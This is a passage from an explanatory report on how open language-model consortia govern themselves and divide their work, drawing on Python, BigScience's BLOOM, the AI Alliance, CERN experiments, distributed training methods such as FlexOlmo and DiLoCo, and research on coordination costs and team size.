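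O'Mahony and Ferraro then examined which of 815 developers held leading posts in 2003. Developers were more likely to hold one if their software had more users or if they had met more of their colleagues in person. After accounting for these and other differences, maintaining more software packages lowered the odds. They put the effect of meeting ten more colleagues at 56%, but compounding their coefficient gives about 73% higher odds.

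Neither figure is very reliable. Only about eight people in the data held leading posts, which is very few for a model with seven predictors. Some of these posts had no fixed term, so their holders may have met more people because they were already leaders. The election results are better evidence that Debian's developers valued organisational skill, though they come from a single project.

After van Rossum left, 62 of Python's 94 eligible core developers voted on how to govern the project, and they preferred an elected steering council to all the alternatives (Python, 2018). One alternative was another single leader. Another, proposed in *PEP 8013*, was a council on which no core developer could sit.

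Python's *PEP 13* (2018) gives broad powers to a council of five people, elected by the core developers after each major release of the language. The council should use these powers as little as possible, seeking consensus first and acting as a final court of appeal. It decides by a majority of those who do not abstain, and members with a conflict of interest must abstain. Two-thirds of the core developers who vote can remove one member or the whole council. Core developers who have done nothing substantial for two years can lose their vote until they return.

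No more than two council members may work for the same employer. Łukasz Langa, a core developer, had warned that a company employing two members of a three-person council could take over the design of the language. Having five seats and limiting each employer to two makes this harder but not impossible. If two members abstained from the archive decision because their employers had an interest in it, two of the remaining three could decide it, and those two might work for the same company. An AI consortium could prevent this by requiring that the members who support a decision come from at least two employers.

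MEDLab, a research group that studies online communities, reports in a case study that since the change Python has had no dispute as heated as the one over PEP 572. The group suggests that five people may have more capacity to resolve conflicts than one. This is plausible, but the PEP 572 dispute was exceptional, and quieter years might have followed under any arrangement.

BigCode has an appointed steering committee. According to its Governance Card, a public record of how the project was run, Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face jointly led the committee. According to *BigCode*, technical decisions began in the working groups. If a group could not agree, its head led a further discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie only as a last resort.

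This arrangement gives participants a say in most decisions and still allows quick answers on matters such as the archive. But the participants did not elect the committee, and its two leaders worked for the companies that supplied the computers. If those companies had disagreed, there was no obvious third party to decide between them. The arrangement suits a project with two closely aligned sponsors, but a third company would probably want a seat on the committee before lending thousands of chips.

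### Foundations with member boards

A foundation can hold a project's money and trademarks so that no single company owns them. When Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation in 2022, the foundation's board included representatives of Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board handles business matters and leaves technical decisions to the people who maintain the software. This protects PyTorch from control by one company more than from control by companies in general. In 2016 the Linux Foundation, which later became PyTorch's parent, ended its individual supporters' right to elect directors, which gave its corporate members more influence.

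The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with dozens of other organisations in 2023, has two linked non-profit bodies: a charity for research and open tools, and a trade association for lobbying and industry standards. Each has a board responsible for finance, legal matters and general oversight. A steering committee advises on strategy across all the projects, but project leaders make the daily decisions.

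To become a member, an organisation must commit to being an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme. Individuals can contribute whether or not their employer is a member. The governance rules set no fee and no formula for allocating board seats, so they do not show how much influence a sponsor gains through its funding.

The archive dispute would go differently in each of the Alliance's three types of project:

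- In a Managed Project, which the Alliance itself runs, the project leaders would decide, and the rules require their decisions to be "community-driven". Contributed data normally carries a permissive licence, so a publisher that had supplied its archive would already have allowed everyone to use it. The board would become involved if someone wanted an exception to the standard licence.
- In a Supported Project, a member organisation stays in charge and the Alliance provides help such as testing or publicity. The member would decide. If it broke the Alliance's requirements, the Alliance could end its support or "rally the community" to find a remedy.
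- In a Member Project, the member controls everything, though it must publish the results under a permissive licence.

These rules make joining easy because companies give up little control. They also leave the Alliance with little power over a company that runs a Supported Project and holds the project's weights, since it may not need the Alliance's help. A stronger board would also have problems, because directors who meet a few times a year would know little about the data and would owe loyalty to their employers.

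A neutral host can help rivals work together. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that competing organisations had cooperated through the library because it could not favour any of them. The library is a public institution with no product to sell, whereas many companies on a foundation's board sell competing products.

### How physics experiments decide

Physics collaborations combine an elected leader with a board of members. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN, each involve thousands of scientists from around 200 institutes. They govern themselves separately from CERN, the treaty body that runs the accelerator. CERN and the national funding agencies sign memoranda of understanding that list what each country's institutes will build, pay for or maintain.

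The memoranda are not legally binding. Institutes keep their promises largely because they want to stay in the experiment and put their names on its papers, and because the agencies review progress and spending together. Each institute has a vote on a collaboration board, which sets policy and elects a spokesperson for a term of about two years. The spokesperson leads the experiment but must rely heavily on persuasion, because universities and national laboratories employ most of the physicists.

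Physicists often fix their method of analysis before looking at the part of the data where a discovery might appear, so that nobody can adjust the method to get the result they want. Anyone who wants to change it afterwards has to convince reviewers from the rest of the collaboration. An AI consortium could similarly agree before training which problems would justify changing the data, and who would check that a reported problem was real.

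Most large scientific collaborations do not work like ATLAS and CMS. *The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) distinguishes four types. Bureaucratic collaborations have a clear hierarchy and written rules. Leaderless ones have formal rules and a division of labour but no single scientific leader. Non-specialised ones have scientific leaders but looser rules and roles. Participatory ones have little formal hierarchy and make decisions collectively. Particle physics collaborations are overwhelmingly participatory.

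The study found that when members depended more on one another to collect data, analyse them and publish the results, they spread leadership more widely and relied less on formal rules. BigScience left final decisions to one company, although we might expect AI projects to spread authority too, because a training run also makes its members highly dependent on one another.

The likely explanation is that dependence in AI projects is mostly one-sided. In a physics experiment, many institutes build essential parts of the detector, so they depend on one another. BigScience's volunteers needed Hugging Face's engineers and its access to the supercomputer much more than Hugging Face needed any one volunteer. A consortium whose members each supplied something essential might find it easier to share authority.

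Chompalov warns against generalising from particle physics even to other sciences, and commercial AI is less similar still. A related study, *How experiments begin* (Genuth, Chompalov and Shrum, 2000), examined 53 collaborations in physics and related fields and found that those with more trouble forming became more formal. Organisers of a consortium with difficult negotiations should therefore expect to write more rules, and should ensure that at least one allows quick decisions during a training run.

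### Authority in 14 language-model projects

Linåker and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how AI projects themselves assign authority. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started with the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, then added some community-led projects they knew about because such projects were missing. One researcher coded each interview by theme and a second reviewed the coding.

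The developers described collaboration on models, data, software, evaluation, computing, and non-technical work such as documentation. Authority varies more between the stages of a project than between projects, because outsiders can work separately on tests and tools but seldom on a training run. A small group usually controls training, and many more people take part after the release.

SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training the Bielik models, while volunteers build data tools and have given more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic language. One of its developers thought that involving 300 people in training would be very inefficient. EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions about two software libraries that many others rely on, but lets volunteers start and lead their own projects.

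The developers had social, economic and technical motives. Some wanted better models for neglected languages, some wanted recognition or new recruits, and others wanted research that anyone could reproduce. Different motives often lead to the same decision. A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS said that taxpayers had paid for the 800,000 GPU-hours used to train Teuken-7B and should get something back. One at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, said that nobody would talk about a model the company kept to itself. Both had reasons to favour an open release, but they might well disagree about removing a valuable archive that made the model look better.

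Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five organisational models. One company or one research institute may lead, several institutes may work together, or a non-profit or a company may sponsor a grassroots community. OpenGPT-X, which produced Teuken-7B, brought together ten German organisations, and its grant agreement gave each partner specific tasks. Assigning tasks this way makes responsibilities clear from the start, but if a late change affects several partners' tasks, they may have to renegotiate.

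A developer at EleutherAI criticised BigScience's way of working, saying that "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus" and that guiding dozens of people requires compromise rather than agreement. This is one person's impression, and BigScience did finish its model. Hugging Face could still have had the last word, since a company can hold that power and let committees spend months trying to agree.

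The study cannot show which arrangement works best because it covers mostly successful, well-known projects and has no failures to compare them with. The researchers interviewed developers, who may remember their own projects favourably, but not the users or outside contributors who may have lost arguments. One of the four authors works for Hugging Face, which led or sponsored two of the projects.

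Safety and responsible AI hardly came up in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing, and the researchers call this striking. They had prepared questions about collaboration, motives and governance, so the developers may have had safety practices they did not think to mention. But none of the decision-making arrangements the developers described gave a person or committee specific authority to stop a training run or a release on safety grounds.

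## How the building of a model is divided among groups

A consortium can divide some of the work on a model among almost any number of people. Linåker and colleagues report that more than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project covering 101 languages run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere. A Yoruba speaker can write example questions without knowing what a Thai speaker is writing, and the organisers can delete a bad contribution without affecting the others.

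Evaluation can also be divided among groups, because anyone with a copy of the model can run another test. A developer at BAAI, a Beijing research institute, told the interviewers that her team could not write every benchmark it needed, so it used other people's. Work on software tools also divides well, though developers waste effort by maintaining rival training frameworks. Some want a sturdy one for production and others a light one for experiments.

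Linåker and colleagues found little open collaboration on post-training, although the work should be easy to divide. Members can collect instructions and good answers separately, and a failed attempt costs little compared with pre-training. BAAI published one such dataset, and within three months outside developers had used it on more than 130 models. The obstacle is mostly organisational. Developers treat their methods as commercially sensitive and change them too quickly to wait for outsiders.

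### Why one training run does not split

Pre-training is different because of how the weights change. In its simplest form, each step of a training run follows the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

where w(t) is the full set of weights after t steps, g(t) is the gradient (the direction in which the error on the latest batch of text grows fastest) and η sets the size of the step. The computers have to work out g(t) from w(t), so they cannot begin a step until they have finished the one before. BLOOM's full batch was about 4.2 million tokens, which means its 366 billion tokens took at least 87,000 steps, one after another.

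Many chips can share the arithmetic of a training step. BLOOM's 384 chips held eight copies of the model, each spread over 48 chips, and each copy processed a different slice of the batch. The copies had to combine their gradients before any could continue. Within a copy, chips also exchanged partial results for every layer. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* advises keeping these per-layer exchanges inside a single machine unless the network is very fast.

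If two members in different cities had shared BLOOM's training run over a connection of one gigabit per second, their chips would have been idle more than 95% of the time. Each training step took about 105 seconds, but sending the gradient afterwards would have taken about 47 minutes. The gradient contains 176 billion numbers, which is 352 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Errors also spread through the whole model, since any batch can change any weight. Before BLOOM, the team spent several months on a trial model with 104 billion weights, which Hugging Face calls a complete failure. The likely cause was a number format that cannot hold values much above 65,000. When a calculation exceeded that limit, training became unstable, and good data could not fix it.

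### BigScience starts with a supercomputer

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are the French bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three discussed what the machine's nearly 2,700 AI chips could offer the field, and soon settled on a language model of about 100 billion weights. Hugging Face and French researchers then applied for computing time, stressing openness, inclusion and responsibility in their application.

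The project had access to the machine before most of the participants joined. The grant set the deadline for preparing the data before the organisers knew how many volunteers would join or what expertise they would have.

More than 1,200 people eventually registered. Jernite and colleagues report that they came from 60 countries, Linåker and colleagues report 66, and Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) gives more than 70. Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released work from only 365 people, 308 of whom they mapped to 38 countries of residence. The larger figures probably count everyone who signed up, and the smaller ones only those whose contributions were recorded.

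The organisers began with 10 working groups and invited participants to propose more, which brought the total to 30. Groups worked on privacy, data sourcing, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), architecture, engineering, several kinds of evaluation, and the project's carbon footprint. A few pursued their own topics, including biomedical text and historical documents. The organisers encouraged people to join several groups so that they could share information between them.

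Each group had one or more chairs. In a guide for volunteers, BigScience told chairs to coordinate the group and summarise its work for everyone else. If nobody else was active, they had to produce a minimal version of the task themselves, which for the dataset groups meant at least downloading Common Crawl. This rule was sensible for a project run in volunteers' spare time, because the next group would always receive something. Chairs mostly put themselves forward, but Wolf could ask one who was doing too little to step down, and BigScience apologised in advance for "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

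### How the groups handed work to each other

Ideally, the data work would have been done in sequence, with one group settling how to respect the rights of the people behind the text, a second finding sources that fit that approach, a third cleaning them and a fourth analysing the result. The date of the training run left no time for this, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues put it.

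Volunteers who spoke a language made most of the decisions about its text. Any three fluent participants could add a language if they promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) reports that fluent speakers also set the thresholds for filtering out spam and garbled text in each language. The engineers kept the sources separate until the final stages so that they could treat each as its provider wished. There was too little hand-picked text for the computing time available, so the team added OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, which made up 38% of the corpus.

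An undetected flaw in the tokenizer would affect every later group's work, because a model's weights are tied to one vocabulary. The designers first trained the tokenizer on text that still contained duplicates. When they inspected the vocabulary, they found entire web addresses stored as single tokens, because some documents repeated them so often. They removed the duplicate lines and trained the tokenizer again.

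To treat many languages fairly, the tokenizer group wanted about 250,000 tokens. With that many, the table that turns tokens into numbers needed 7.2 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary layer of the model. The chips holding the table would have run short of memory while most of the others had plenty to spare, so the engineers had to treat the table as a separate layer and rebalance the whole model. The size of the final vocabulary also had to be divisible by 128 to suit the chips.

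Smaller research questions were much easier to hand over. A task force inside the architecture group compared training objectives (what the model should learn to predict). *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) records that it did nearly all of this on chips lent by Google, so nobody else had to wait for those machines. The task force then passed the architecture group a recommendation.

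### How they chose the final design

The architecture group had one attempt, and Jean Zay's operators had allotted the project 18 weeks. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group tried to use that time well.

The team began by testing components on models of 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the final size. A method called ALiBi, which gives the model the distance between words, raised the average score on 27 tasks from 41.7 to 43.7, where guessing would give 33.3, and the team adopted it. An extra layer meant to keep training stable lowered the score from 43.5 to 42.2, but the team adopted it too because it had steadied the troubled 104-billion-weight trial. The final run used a safer number format, which may have made the layer unnecessary. The team lacked the resources for a second full-size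 run to find out, so it accepted a slightly lower score to reduce the risk of a much larger loss.

The group then chose the model's size. A scaling law, a formula fitted to small models to predict how large ones will perform, gave an optimum of 392 billion weights and 165 billion tokens. The group wanted 300–400 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would get enough text. Because the amount of computing was fixed, more tokens meant fewer weights, about 160–200 billion. The group timed 20 designs on the machine and shortlisted three. It chose the one with 70 layers, which ran about 3% faster than the 82-layer runner-up.

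A better scaling law appeared while this work was under way. Following it would have meant training a model with 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens, but BigScience's corpus contained only about 341 billion. The architecture group could not have followed the law even if it had appeared earlier, because another group would have had to find three times as much text. The team responded by training on 25 billion repeated tokens at the end.

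The run went smoothly. One or two chips failed each week, but the team had spare machines and saved its progress every three hours. The worst software and storage problems caused delays of 5–10 hours.

### What went badly

The organisers acknowledge that consensus worked poorly with fixed deadlines. When the groups could not settle something in time, Hugging Face usually assigned staff to solve it. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this. Microsoft's developers also spent many weeks on the training.

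BigScience never became a legal entity. Volunteers could join without asking their employers to approve a formal partnership, which helped recruitment. But the project could not pay contributors or buy data licences, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. The work depended on volunteers' enthusiasm and their other commitments.

In a survey of BigScience participants, respondents rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late got lost among the channels, and many respondents wanted firmer direction. Only 24 people answered, about 2% of those registered, and they were probably among the more committed. But the organisers also saw a need for more coordination. They wish they had mapped earlier which tasks depended on which, and they advise future projects to hire programme managers at the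 start. BigScience had one full-time and one part-time programme manager.

Akiki and colleagues also concede that a few modelling and engineering groups could have built a multilingual model on their own from existing web data. Most of the 30 groups existed to make the model more representative and responsible, and to give researchers a project worth joining. Those are reasonable aims, but a consortium that copies the structure should expect more breadth rather than a faster route to a working model.

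### Public proposals and code review

Since BLOOM, researchers have tried three ways to ease the bottleneck. Marin, which Stanford University researchers launched in 2025, keeps training as a single run but opens the decisions about it to others.

A participant first posts a public proposal explaining what an experiment should test. Someone writes the experiment as code and submits it as a "pull request", the usual way to propose a change to open-source software. Other people criticise the code before the maintainers accept it. Marin's computers then run that exact code, and anyone can watch the results arrive. The participants record the outcome under the original proposal, even when the idea fails. Marin also runs a "speedrun" contest, in which outsiders try to train the best small model for a given amount of computing.

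The team trained an 8-billion-weight model this way on 12.7 trillion tokens, and reported that the model beat Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 model on 14 of 19 benchmarks. It then used the method for a 32-billion-weight model, but sudden jumps in the error kept interrupting the run. After smaller fixes failed, the team changed part of the architecture midway. In the last phase, it found that its shuffling method had mixed the data badly and that some test questions had leaked into the training text, so it returned to an earlier saved version and repeated the phase.

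Public review had not caught either problem, but it left a record that other groups can learn from, which is more than most developers offer. For a consortium, Marin's method is an easy improvement on BigScience's chat channels and shared documents because members who join late can read why the project made each choice, though it does not let two members train at once.

### Training parts separately on private data

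FlexOlmo, which Ai2 and its collaborators published in July 2025, changes the model so that members can train parts of it on their own. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, and a small component called the router picks the parts, or "experts", that handle each token. Developers normally train the experts together, so that they learn to complement one another. FlexOlmo avoids this in four steps:

1. One organisation trains an ordinary model on public data and gives everyone a copy.
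2. Each data owner adds a new expert beside the public one and trains only the new expert, on its own computers and its own data. The public part stays frozen, so every owner trains against the same fixed reference.
3. Each owner also produces a short list of numbers that summarises its subject matter, which the router uses to decide which tokens to send to that expert.
4. The owners hand over their experts and summaries, and the organiser joins them into one model. The data never leave their owners.

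The researchers tried this with seven specialised datasets, including news, code and academic papers, and built a model with 37 billion weights. Over 31 tasks, it scored on average 41% better, in relative terms, than the public model alone, and about 10% better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. It also beat a conventional mixture-of-experts model trained with the same amount of computing on all the data in one place.

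The design would also make the newspaper archive dispute far easier to resolve. If the publisher had trained its own expert, the consortium could remove that expert without discarding 720,000 GPU-hours of computation. However, people who had already downloaded the full model would still have it.

Private data can also leak through an expert's weights. When the researchers tried to extract training passages from the combined model, they recovered about 0.7% of those they tested. That rate may be acceptable for news but not for medical records. An owner of sensitive data would need extra protection, which usually makes the expert perform worse.

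The larger doubt is whether the method would work with real organisations. The researchers played the part of all seven data owners, so every expert was honestly trained and arrived on time in the right format. Real members would be less uniform. Somebody must also still pay for the public model in the first step, which is an ordinary training run that cannot be divided.

### Training at distant sites

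The third approach keeps a single model but lets the sites exchange updates much less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known version, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. Every site starts a round with the same weights, θ(t−1). It then trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and site i arrives at weights θᵢ(t). The sites compare how far each has moved and average the differences:

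Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

where k is the number of sites. They treat this average as if it were a gradient and apply the outer update:

m(t) = μ m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η [Δ(t) + μ m(t)]

Here m(t) is momentum, which carries over changes from earlier rounds, and the researchers set μ to 0.9 and η to 0.7. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the rule just averages the sites' weights.

For example, suppose one weight starts the first round at 1.00. Site A moves it to 0.90 and site B to 0.94, so Δ is 0.08. Momentum starts at zero, so m is also 0.08. The new value is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.894. This moves the weight further than either site did, on the assumption that a direction both sites agree on is probably worth following.

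In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training on the same amount of data with an exchange at every step. For a model of BLOOM's size, 500 steps would take over 14 hours, so a 47-minute exchange would take up only about 5% of the time.

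A small model trained at one company is weak evidence of what a consortium could do, but later projects have trained much larger models across distant sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing, and 96% when all were in the United States. Streaming DiLoCo, from early 2025, sends the weights in pieces while training continues, which removes sudden peaks in traffic. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets the other sites continue when one is slow or fails. Its developers trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second.

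Covenant-72B, also from 2026, is closer to a volunteer project. Its organisers let anyone with suitable hardware join over the internet, and their software scored each participant's update before using it. The participants trained the model's 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens without a supercomputer. By the 6ND rule, this took about a fifth more computing than BLOOM's final run.

So a large training run no longer has to happen in one place, at least at this scale. Members still have to agree on one architecture, one tokenizer and one set of training rules, and every site needs enough chips to hold a full copy of the model (48 for BLOOM). Each site also ends up with the weights, so the consortium cannot keep a dangerous model from its own members or easily stop one of them from publishing it. It therefore has to decide on release before the first exchange between sites.

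### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, proposes that institutions and whole countries build one open base model together without pooling their data or computing power. Each member would then adapt the model to its own laws, languages and priorities, producing a "sovereign" version. The Alliance's non-profit research body hosts the project, and a board drawn from the largest contributors is to govern it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined as chief science adviser.

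The launch announcement described an aim and reported no trained model. The Alliance left the architecture, the timetable and the choice of models to a workshop in Paris on 7–8 May. FlexOlmo and the DiLoCo family show that the aim is technically plausible, but they differ in whether a country could later withdraw its contribution. It could do so if Tapestry used separate experts, as FlexOlmo does, but not if Tapestry used shared updates, as DiLoCo does, because every member's data would then influence all the weights.

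The promise of sovereign versions should make it easier to recruit members, since nobody has to win every argument about values, but it also postpones the hardest arguments. The base model's vocabulary and data mix will determine how well it handles each language, and a member with little computing power may be unable to correct a poor base model through later training. A board of major contributors seems likely to favour its own members' languages.

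### Conway's law

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. He reasoned that people who make two parts of a system have to talk to make the parts fit together, and that if they don't, they will either avoid building a connection or build a bad one. He gave the example of a contractor that assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

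Anecdotes like this are easy to find, so researchers have looked for better tests. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak compared pairs of programs that did the same job, one from a company and one from a scattered open-source community. In every pair the community's program was more modular, so a change in one part was less likely to affect others. Conway would predict this, although open-source founders may also choose modular designs to attract volunteers. In a related 2008 study of Windows Vista, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili found that measures of how Microsoft had organised the engineers behind each component predicted which components would fail with about 86% precision, better than measures of the code itself.

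The evidence against a strict law comes mainly from open-source software. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies in 2016 and found that the pattern was common but not universal within and between companies, and generally did not hold in open collaborative projects. People in those projects often worked on closely connected code without direct contact, apparently because they could read one another's changes and test the result.

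BigScience partly fits Conway's law, which holds that a system's structure mirrors that of the organisation that built it. Its corpus was divided like its membership, with separate sources and filters for each community of speakers, and its participants complained most about the links between groups. The trained model has no such divisions, because the training run mixed all the data together. FlexOlmo deliberately divides the model, with one expert for each data owner. This suits the members, but it could leave users with a model whose strengths depend on who joined.

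Marin relies on the exception that Colfer and Baldwin found, in the hope that a public record can replace much of the conversation. That should work for data, code and experimental plans, which a stranger can read and check. It works much less well for weights, because reading another group's update does not show what that group taught the model.

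## What coordination costs: evidence from scientific collaborations

A project with n organisations has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might need to talk to each other, so twenty organisations make 190 pairs. If they form four clusters of five, and only the cluster leaders deal with other clusters, the number falls to 46, with ten pairs inside each cluster and six between leaders.

Suppose each of the 20 organisations lends one full-time engineer, and each link takes an hour a week from each of the two engineers it connects. With all 190 links in use, every engineer spends 19 hours of a 40-hour week on coordination, which adds up to 380 of the project's 800 hours. With 46 links, the total falls to 92 hours, freeing the equivalent of about seven full-time engineers.

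In practice, some teams need to talk much more than others. The people who clean the data may need to talk daily to the people who train models on it, while two translation teams may never need to speak. BigScience's 30 working groups had 435 possible links, and most would have been useless. Clusters also give their leaders more work and make messages pass through more people. A question from a member of one cluster to a member of another passes through two leaders, which makes three conversations. If each conversation distorts one message in ten, 27% arrive distorted. The number of links also doesn't show which teams belong together. Five clusters of four would need only 40 links, but that arrangement would be a mistake if it separated two teams working on the same problem.

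Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, used the same count in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now called Brooks's law. In the example without clusters, ten engineers have 310 hours a week left for useful work, twenty have 420, and thirty have only 330. Newcomers also need training from colleagues who are already behind, and somebody has to divide the tasks again. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. The law applies least to work that people can do separately, such as writing test questions in different languages.

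Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about team size and productivity from the public records of open-source projects. Some found that developers in larger teams each produce less, and others that output grows faster than the team. The choice of projects probably explains part of the disagreement. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), one side studied popular projects with more than 50 active developers, while the other took a random sample made up mostly of small projects.

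In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) sampled 201 projects across the full range of team sizes. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and changes in how developers worked on one another's code explained the fall. This supports the reasoning behind Brooks's law more than the law itself, because total output can still rise. If a team doubles in size and output per person drops by 30%, the team still produces 40% more. The researchers counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 294 days as a team member, so the average for a large project includes many people who fixed one bug and left.

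### Two studies of university projects

The best-known evidence on collaboration between institutions comes from a 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler. It covered 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999 under a programme meant to bring disciplines and universities together. Cummings and Kiesler asked the investigators how they had coordinated the work and what it had produced, including new knowledge, tools and trained students.

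Projects spread over more universities reported less coordination and fewer good outcomes. Projects with more disciplines reported about as many good outcomes as those with fewer, which surprised people who expected physicists and biologists to misunderstand one another. Researchers in the same building can clear up a misunderstanding over lunch, even if they work in different disciplines, but those at different universities have to arrange a call, and perhaps a contract. Bringing researchers together in person somewhat reduced the disadvantage of working across universities.

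In a second, much larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) examined 491 projects with the same funder and again found that projects involving more universities had fewer coordination activities and fewer outcomes. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators stood out as predictors of success. In a further test, the researchers found that the shortage of coordination accounted for the shortage of outcomes.

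This suggests that a collaboration between universities can do well if its members coordinate enough. The projects that most needed to coordinate did so least, presumably because each meeting or handover took more effort. But the study compared how much the investigators coordinated and did not estimate what their hours cost, so an organiser cannot use it to work out how many managers to hire.

Both studies should be read with caution because the investigators judged their own projects. People whose project went well may remember it as well organised, which could inflate the link between coordination and success. This bias explains less of the link between success and the number of universities, because that number is a matter of record. However, an investigator in a project with eight universities may not know about everything the other seven produced, and so may under-report its results.

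Nobody assigned universities to projects at random either. Some teams may have added partners because the funder liked large collaborations, and others because the problem was too hard for one university. Either reason would make projects with many universities look worse, even if coordination caused no problems.

In 2013, Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues addressed the problem of self-reports by counting the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more institutions or disciplines. The earlier finding that working across disciplines adds little difficulty therefore looks less secure than the finding about institutions.

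The two original studies also predate shared documents and cheap video calls, which should have made it easier to work at a distance. In 2023 Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared remote and on-site teams across 20 million papers and 4 million patents from 1960 to 2020. Remote teams were consistently less likely to produce breakthroughs, but the study relied on a measure of originality that other researchers now dispute.

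Better tools do little about differences between institutions. A video call, for example, will not make two legal departments agree on who owns a patent. In slides published by INSciTS, a network of researchers who study scientific teams, Cummings listed these differences separately from the effects of distance. Universities have different rules on patents, overheads, research ethics and promotion, and some teach in semesters while others teach in quarters. He presented the list as work in progress and did not estimate how much each difference adds to coordination costs.

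A study of a single company helps separate the two effects because its offices shared an owner and a set of rules. *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization* covers 493 projects at a professional services firm over five years and measures their success by earnings rather than participants' recollections. Managers generally avoided staffing a project from several sites unless a distant expert would help to meet the customer's needs. Dispersed projects earned more when the expertise was well matched to the work. For a consortium, this is an argument for recruiting members to fill particular gaps rather than recruiting as many as possible.

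### Team size and new ideas

Large teams produce less original research than small ones, according to the best-known study of the question, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017). It analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and *Nature* published a version in 2019. The finding weakens one possible reason for a consortium to accept slower work, that a larger team would produce more original research.

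Their measure depends on how later papers cite a given paper. If they cite it without the earlier work it drew on, it seems to have displaced that work, and the researchers call it disruptive. If they cite both, it has developed the earlier work. The score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B is the number that cite it together with at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. D runs from −1 (purely developmental) to 1 (purely disruptive).

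Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The data covered only journals, so the evidence on papers is weakest for computing, the field that includes AI.

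Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it mostly reflects the length of reference lists. For example, a paper with F = 8, B = 2 and R = 10 has D = 0.3. If it had listed more references, some later papers would have moved from F to B, and R would have grown. With F = 6, B = 4 and R = 30, D would drop to 0.05, although the paper's findings would be the same. Larger teams do list more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had similar lists, larger teams came out as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

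Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objecting that the new measure classes almost everything important as disruptive. One of their examples is a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 on making an exotic state of matter from sodium atoms, soon after another group had made it from rubidium. The old measure gives the paper −0.55, which fits work that built on a recent discovery, and the new one gives it +0.61. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old measure, 106 are positive on the new one.

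Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, and found that larger teams were still more likely to be among the most developmental 5%. That answers only part of the criticism, because large teams could be unusually common at both extremes. In an earlier defence, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found that the average disruption score also falls with team size after allowing for reference length. They also said that counting citations for only five years can reverse the result, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to be recognised. But Huang and Xie got their reversed result for every period they tried, from two years to thirty.

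Huang and Xie have shown that the old measure is a poor basis for comparing teams whose reference lists differ, and their opponents have shown that the new one has a serious flaw. Until there is a better measure, the number of authors is a weak guide to originality. The dispute matters less for a consortium such as EUROPA, which wants to develop existing ideas by building an open version of a kind of model that already exists. Such a project would not fail because a small team elsewhere had a more original idea.

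### What the National Academies concluded

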